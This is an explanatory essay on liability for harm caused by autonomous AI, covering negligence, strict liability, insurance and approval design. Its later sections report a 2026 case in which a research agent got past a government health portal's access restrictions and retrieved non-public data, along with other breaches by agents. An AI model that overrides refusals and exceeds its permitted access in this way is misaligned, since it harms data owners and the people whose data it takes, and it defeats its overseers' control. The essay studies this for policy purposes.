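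Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that developers or deployers are "highly likely" to be liable for harm from AI "acting autonomously", unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. This falls short of strict liability, because negligence still requires a failure to take reasonable care. A manufacturer can foresee that its robots will sometimes swerve into people and still have done everything reasonable to prevent it. The taskforce also concedes, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, that courts may find it difficult to hold providers of highly autonomous agents liable unless the law develops.

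English law also treats a machine differently from an employee who does the same job. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's negligence, so it pays even if it did nothing wrong itself. It cannot be vicariously liable for an AI, because an AI is not a legal person who can commit a wrong. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wanted to remove this difference, so that a hospital that would have to pay for a nurse's dosing error would also have to pay for the same error by a pump. The group would judge the pump by the standard of a careful nurse until pumps outperformed nurses, and then by the standard of comparable pumps.

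The taskforce's final statement reaches a similar result for some victims. Hospitals owe patients, and employers owe workers, certain duties that they cannot pass on to others. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a hospital that breaches such a duty through a faulty AI is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in using the AI. The hospital can then seek a contribution from the developer. The pedestrian is neither a patient nor a worker, so this rule would not help her.

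English courts have ways to deal with missing evidence. They can draw inferences against a defendant who failed to keep records. Where several parties each breached a duty, it may be enough that one of them materially contributed to the harm. According to the final statement, there is no reason in principle why courts could not apply this approach to AI.

The taskforce concluded that a developer that has sent out updates to reduce risks may be more likely to owe a duty of care than one that has not, which could discourage safety work. A&O Shearman thinks the risk of being sued for not updating will outweigh this effect. The new EU directive avoids the problem by basing control on the ability to send updates.

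### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists would start by asking who could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. The expert group calls this party the "cheapest cost avoider". If that party has to pay for accidents, it has a reason to take precautions only when they cost less than the harm they prevent.

Suppose the 1,000 delivery robots injure 20 people a year, at an average cost of €30,000 per injury. Shop staff could watch every trip on a screen, the delivery company could slow the robots down in busy streets, or the manufacturer could improve the software. Watching every trip would cost a lot in wages and prevent few injuries, since people struggle to stay attentive.

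| Precaution | Yearly cost | Injuries left | Cost of injuries | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 20 | €600,000 | €600,000 |
| Shops watch every trip | €300,000 | 16 | €480,000 | €780,000 |
| Delivery company slows the robots | €90,000 | 12 | €360,000 | €450,000 |
| Manufacturer improves the software | €150,000 | 5 | €150,000 | €300,000 |
| Slower robots and improved software | €240,000 | 3 | €90,000 | €330,000 |

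Improving only the software gives the lowest total cost. Slowing the robots would be worthwhile without the software improvement, but after it, slowing them would cost €90,000 and prevent two injuries costing €60,000 in total.

If the manufacturer pays for injuries, it will improve the software, because this reduces its total cost from €600,000 to €300,000. If the delivery company pays, it will slow the robots, which brings its total cost to €450,000. If the shops pay, they will not watch the trips, because paying for all 20 injuries is cheaper than watching.

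A delivery company that had to pay for the harm could also ask the manufacturer for better software. The improvement would save the company €300,000 a year, twice what it costs, so the two should be able to agree on a price. But if 50 delivery companies had 20 robots each, each would save only €6,000 a year, and none would pay for the whole improvement by itself. If the manufacturer were liable instead, the companies would not need to organize. Pedestrians could not organize to pay for the improvement, because they do not know in advance which of them a robot will hit.

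Suppose instead that most injuries happen on icy hills, so the improvement prevents only two of the 20 injuries. The improvement would cost €150,000 and save €60,000, while slowing the robots would still cost €90,000 and save €240,000. The delivery company should then pay, because it decides how fast the robots go on those hills.

The shops should pay if they ignore a simple and effective warning. Suppose a robot stuck on a kerb stops and asks the shop to send someone to move it before people trip over it. Answering these requests might cost €10,000 a year and prevent four injuries, or €120,000 worth of harm. But a request that gave staff two seconds to prevent a collision would not justify making the shops pay, since few people could respond in time.

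The argument also supports compensating the pedestrian when nobody was careless. After the software improvement, the robots still injure five people a year. Under negligence law, those five bear the cost of €150,000 themselves. Under strict liability, the manufacturer bears it, which adds €150 a year to the cost of each robot. Delivery companies then have to account for those injuries when deciding whether robots are cheaper than couriers on bicycles.

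Courts and lawmakers rarely have figures this good, and the manufacturer usually knows most about the cost and effect of a software change. Members of the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies disagreed about cars for related reasons. Some argued that manufacturers would be the cheapest cost avoiders once technology caused most accidents. Others replied that owners still decide when and where to drive, and would pay for the manufacturer's insurance through the price of the car anyway.

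### When control is shared

The argument becomes harder to apply when more than one party should act. Suppose slowing the robots costs only €40,000. The best result is then to slow them and improve the software, for a total cost of €280,000. If only the manufacturer pays for injuries, the delivery company has no financial reason to slow the robots. If only the delivery company pays, the manufacturer has no reason to improve the software unless someone pays for the improvement.

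Splitting the cost of injuries equally does not solve this, because each company has a reason to leave the precautions to the other. If the robots are already slow, better software would prevent nine more injuries, worth €270,000. The manufacturer's half of that saving is €135,000, less than the €150,000 it would have to spend. If the software is already better, slowing the robots would prevent two more injuries, but the delivery company would spend €40,000 to save €30,000.

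No other fixed split works either, because the shares that the two companies would have to bear add up to more than 100%. The manufacturer would have to bear at least 56% of the cost of injuries to have a reason to improve the software of slow robots, and the delivery company at least 67% to have a reason to reduce the speed of robots that had better software. The Parliament's plan to divide the cost by degree of control would ensure that the pedestrian was paid, but one of the companies might still not take a worthwhile precaution.

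Combining strict and fault-based liability can work better. The manufacturer could be strictly liable except for injuries that the delivery company could have prevented by driving at a reasonable speed, which the company would pay for. With better software, failing to slow down would cost the company €60,000 a year, so it would spend the €40,000 to slow down. The manufacturer would pay for the remaining injuries and would still save €270,000 by spending €150,000 on the software. This depends on courts having the robots' records, which they need to tell which injuries a lower speed would have prevented. The expert group wanted manufacturers to build in such recording. If records were missing, it wanted courts to presume what they would have shown.

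### When the best-placed party cannot pay

Suppose the manufacturer is a small company with only €100,000. If it does nothing, it faces claims of €600,000 but can lose only its €100,000. The software improvement costs €150,000, so the company loses less by going bankrupt, and the injured people recover at most a sixth of their losses.

The Parliament's rule that the other operators cover a shortfall would require the delivery company to pay the remaining €500,000. That would compensate the victims and give the company a reason to check a manufacturer's finances before buying its robots. But a small delivery company might also be unable to pay.

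Compulsory insurance deals with both problems if insurers can judge the risk. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a policy for the manufacturer would cost €600,000 a year without the software improvement and €150,000 with it, so spending €150,000 on the software would save €450,000 in premiums. If the manufacturer could not afford even the lower premium, it could not sell the robots, although an established company might. However, insurers have few past claims from which to calculate a premium for a new kind of robot, a problem the European Parliament acknowledged in 2020. If insurers charge every manufacturer the same premium, careful manufacturers subsidize careless ones, and no manufacturer can lower its premium by improving its software.

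The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies also suggested compensation funds for people who have a valid claim but cannot collect the money. A fund could pay the pedestrian if every company involved were bankrupt. It would do little to prevent future accidents unless manufacturers with more dangerous robots had to contribute more.

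## Software agents that act on a user's behalf

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal by planning and carrying out many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a password. It can affect anyone whose computer system it can reach, whereas a delivery robot can injure only people close to it. In June 2026 an agent run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching public spending on medicines.

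Unlike the manufacturer of a robot lawnmower, the maker of an agent cannot list most of the ways people will use it, because users can give the agent any task they can describe. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a think tank paper produced with the Ada Lovelace Institute, points out that users may set only a broad goal and that nobody programs in advance how the agent will reach it. The agent may also affect people who never agreed to deal with an agent and do not know they are dealing with one.

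No one can read every step an agent takes. After the breach came to light, OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. If all of that were plain text, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 63 million years. OpenAI used AI models to help with the search, which cost more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

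### The Medicare breach

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it trains models on research questions like those users might ask, to teach the models to find and interpret public information. The agent was supposed to use published statistics to answer one such question, about spending per person on medicines for skin conditions.

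The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got round the restrictions on the Medicare portal, where researchers look up aggregate statistics, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

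| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. in Canberra, which is late morning on 18 June in California |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, having found it in a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
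| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

Albanese criticized OpenAI for waiting four weeks after it found the breach. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first but should have shared partial information sooner. OpenAI had taken even longer, almost eight weeks, to notice the breach. The agency had not noticed it either, and Kwon agreed that it might never have done so without the email. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids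 full public glare* (2026), OpenAI has promised to notify affected organizations immediately and to monitor new models more closely during training.

Some of the first statements about the incident proved unreliable. OpenAI reported in its email that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but later said publicly that the model had retrieved some. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, initially described the agents' contact with three other government websites as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI then disclosed that its agents had obtained system settings and logs from a crime statistics tool in New South Wales, and settings from a health reporting system in Victoria. This partly supports Kwon's reason for waiting, though OpenAI could have sent an early warning and corrected it later.

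OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records, and Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The government still had to investigate and secure the portal, and the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site.

### Australia's response

The Australian Federal Police has not opened a criminal investigation, because nobody has formally reported a crime. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wanted Australia to prosecute OpenAI. The lawyer Blaine Hattie explained in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* why that would be difficult. Australian law makes it an offence to access restricted data without authorization, but an agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company had any intent the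 offence requires, even though possibly nobody there directed or foresaw what the agent did.

The same problem arises in the United States. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And The Looming Problem Of Criminal Scienter* gives the example of a struggling hospital that has an agent choose billing codes and submit invoices. If the agent overcharged, prosecutors might find no one who meant to commit fraud.

On 10 November the Australian government published 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and accepted all of them. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would have to examine the company's precautions instead of its intentions. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the offence as targeting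 the company that developed the model, so it might not apply to a business that recklessly gave someone else's model access to its accounts.

Albanese also announced a regulator that could penalize AI companies for breaking mandatory safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. The review had recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Companies currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

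Companies that report promptly are expected to receive some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That protection seems necessary because without it, a company that searched its old records thoroughly would face more penalties than one that never looked.

The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027. It decided in July to legislate, before it knew about the breach. Its national plan of December 2025 had relied on existing laws. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, the AI ethicist Rebecca Johnson compared that approach to regulating drones with road rules.

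### Who could be sued, and for what

OpenAI developed the model, ran the agent and set the task, so the responsible company is easy to identify. With commercial agents, several parties usually share these roles. For example, a market research firm might rent an agent from a software company that built it on a large developer's model. When an analyst at the firm asks the agent for sales of skin creams by district, it might bypass the restrictions on a pharmacy chain's database and copy customers' prescriptions.

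| Party | What it controls | Possible argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model responds when a website refuses access | It trained the model to get past obstacles without teaching it which ones to respect |
| Maker of the agent product | The agent's tools, default permissions and warnings | It gave the agent more access than research requires |
| Research firm | Which accounts and data the agent can use, and who supervises it | It let the agent run without supervision |
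| Analyst | The wording of the task and the answers to approval requests | The analyst approved a request that described the intrusion |
| Pharmacy chain | The security of its database | It left customers' data poorly protected |

Strict liability helps very little here. The pharmacy chain cannot recover the cost of its investigation under the new EU Product Liability Directive, because only individuals can claim under it. Its customers cannot claim for the leak itself, because the directive does not cover invasions of privacy, although a customer who developed a medically recognized psychological illness could claim for that. EU data protection law is more useful to customers because it allows compensation for distress, but they would have to show that the company they sued had broken that law.

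The chain could sue for negligence instead, but courts in many countries restrict such claims for purely financial loss, and the chain's own poor security might reduce its compensation.

The developer could argue that it did not foresee the intrusion. Dana McKay, a technology researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, considers it disingenuous to call the OpenAI agent "misaligned", because its makers program such models to overcome obstacles. If that is right, a developer can foresee that an agent may treat a refusal as an obstacle to overcome, especially now that the Medicare breach is public. The UK taskforce thought developers of general-purpose models would usually not be liable for uses they could not foresee, but the analyst used this agent for ordinary research. In California, the developer could not defend itself by blaming the agent's autonomy.

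A claim against the analyst is less promising if the request was ordinary. Interface asks whether the user should have worded an ambiguous instruction more carefully or the developer should have made the agent handle ambiguity better. For a request about sales figures, the second answer is more convincing, since few people would think to tell the agent not to break into anything. The claim against the analyst would be stronger if the instruction had been to get the figures "whatever it takes". The research firm would normally be vicariously liable for the analyst's carelessness at work but, at least in English law, not for what the agent did.

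The research firm might pay more than its share. According to Interface, businesses that deploy AI often bear most of the legal burden because their suppliers have more bargaining power in contract negotiations. To make claims easier, Interface suggests holding the developer and the other companies that shaped the agent jointly responsible. But the chain may never discover that an agent entered its database, or whose agent it was. Interface therefore also recommends that agents carry identification and that their operators log what they do.

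### Why frequent approval requests can protect less

Many agents ask for permission before they take a risky step. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of such requests. This does not show that users were careless, because someone who studied every request would also approve 93% if only 7% were bad. To measure how well users check requests, a maker could insert a few harmless test requests that users should refuse and count how many they approve.

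The more often an agent asks for approval, the less time the user has to review each request. Someone who can spend 20 minutes a day on approvals has a minute for each of 20 requests, but only three seconds for each of 400. The additional requests also mostly concern safer steps. If one request a day is dangerous, it is one in 20 in the first case and one in 400 in the second. A user who has just approved 300 harmless requests expects the next one to be harmless too, which is how automation complacency develops. An approval given after three seconds therefore shows who clicked, but is weak evidence that they reviewed the request.

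Even a user who reads each request carefully may miss a problem, because each request shows only one step. Opening a public website, trying a second address after a refusal and saving a file can each look acceptable. The user might object only if the request showed the steps together and included the fact that the site had already refused access.

Experienced users are more likely to let an agent work without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Most turns lasted less than a minute, but the longest grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between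 October 2025 and January 2026. Models have improved since then, so the longest turns are probably longer now.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That may work well for programmers, who can run the code and see whether it fails. But the figures do not show how many harmful steps users caught, and some interruptions may only mean that users had changed their minds. The owner of a website the agent visits also lacks the user's option to interrupt it.

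### Permissions, logs and stopping safely

Restricting what an agent can do works even if nobody is watching it. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, says in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that an agent's autonomy "always begins with something a human hands it", such as a task, a password or a tool. People can therefore limit an agent by giving it fewer of these.

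In May 2026, a month before the breach, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, warned organizations about AI systems with excessive access and about automated actions without adequate safeguards. Digital Watch's *Australia's ASD outlines AI opportunities and risks in cyber defence* summarizes the agency's advice, which includes setting clear limits, keeping humans in oversight, running the systems in isolated environments and giving them only the access they need. The advice is for organizations that use AI to defend their own networks, but the same precautions suit other agents. The agency's separate guidance, *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, tells organizations to name an executive who is accountable for the risks of their own AI use. If the organization rents an agent, though, that executive may be unable to find out how its model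 was trained.

As Walsh argued, OpenAI could have prevented the breach by disconnecting the agent's computer from the internet. During training, it could have given the agent saved copies of public web pages instead. But customers buy research agents to search the live internet. A list of permitted websites might not have helped, because the Medicare portal was a sensible place to look for the statistics. The agent needed a limit on what it could do there, for example a rule that stopped its attempts and alerted a person when the site refused access. Such a rule is hard to write, because the software must distinguish a refusal from an ordinary error such as a mistyped address.

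Logs of an agent's actions can prevent harm only if someone checks them in time. OpenAI's records let it find the Medicare breach, but only eight weeks late. Automated monitoring can be faster, but people still have to act on the alerts. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by other agents in late June 2026, but staff let the test continue, and agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face the following month.

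Makers can also design an agent so that people can reverse its actions. It might keep deleted files for a month, or hold each payment for an hour so that the user can cancel it. This protects against mistaken purchases better than against leaks, because nobody can undo a company's having seen the data. The agent therefore has to ask before it opens a confidential file.

A software agent's stop button needs to be designed as carefully as a drug pump's. If an agent is moving a traveller to a later flight and stops after cancelling the old ticket but before buying the new one, the traveller is left without a flight. Reserving the new seat first would be safer, because the user could then stop the agent at any point and still have a flight.

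### Liability that follows autonomy

Interface proposes sorting agents into five levels of autonomy, partly modelled on British law on driverless cars. At Levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user bears most of the liability. At Levels 3 and 4, responsibility begins to shift to developers. At Level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, so developers bear more of the liability, and lawmakers might consider making it strict. The levels would help courts judge how much care to expect from each party, but would not replace existing law.

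The principle is fair, since people should not have to pay for what they could not control. But the developer largely decides how autonomous an agent is and which controls its users get. Interface considers this an advantage because greater liability for fully autonomous agents would give developers a reason to sell agents with real control points, such as a request for approval before each payment.

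But developers would also have a reason to add control points that do not work. For example, an agent might make 100 wrong purchases a year, costing €1,000 each, under a rule that makes the developer pay 80% of losses if the agent's autonomy is high and 20% if it is low. The developer could then add so many approval requests that users catch only ten of the mistakes.

| | High autonomy, no approval requests | Lower autonomy, many approval requests |
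|---|---|---|
| Total losses | €100,000 | €90,000 |
| Maker pays | €80,000 | €18,000 |
| Users pay | €20,000 | €72,000 |

The approval requests prevent €10,000 of losses but save the maker €62,000, while users pay more than three times as much as before. A court could avoid this by counting an approval step as user control only if tests showed that users caught most harmful requests. The maker would then have to design requests that users could judge, and would gain nothing from adding more.

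Users also influence an agent's level of autonomy, for example when they switch off approvals to save time. Interface worries that users might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they expected the developer to pay for any damage, so it would keep users partly liable at every level. It also acknowledges that nobody has a reliable way to measure an agent's autonomy. British ministers will decide which cars count as self-driving, but no equivalent authority approves agents, so the maker's own description might determine who pays. The Key Largo jury, however, did not treat such a label as decisive, since it assigned Tesla part of the fault even though Autopilot was only a Level 2 system.

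### Insurers' exclusions

Interface suggests that insurers should pay people harmed by agents first and recover the money afterwards, as insurers of automated cars do in Britain. Some insurers have instead been moving to exclude AI from their cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to business liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, for any use of AI, in policies that protect company directors and professionals against claims.

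Insurers have reason to be cautious about covering agents, because a faulty release of one model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders in the same week. Car accidents mostly happen independently, so an insurer can predict roughly how many it will pay for in a year. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. As with delivery robots, insurers also have few past claims to go on.

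An insurance exclusion leaves liability unchanged, but the victim may then have a claim against a company that cannot pay. The research firm might assume that its ordinary business policy covered the agent and discover the exclusion only after the pharmacy chain had sued. Compulsory insurance would solve this only if some insurer was willing to sell the cover. An insurer might be more willing if it could cap its total payout for any one model and require precautions such as narrow permissions and complete logs.
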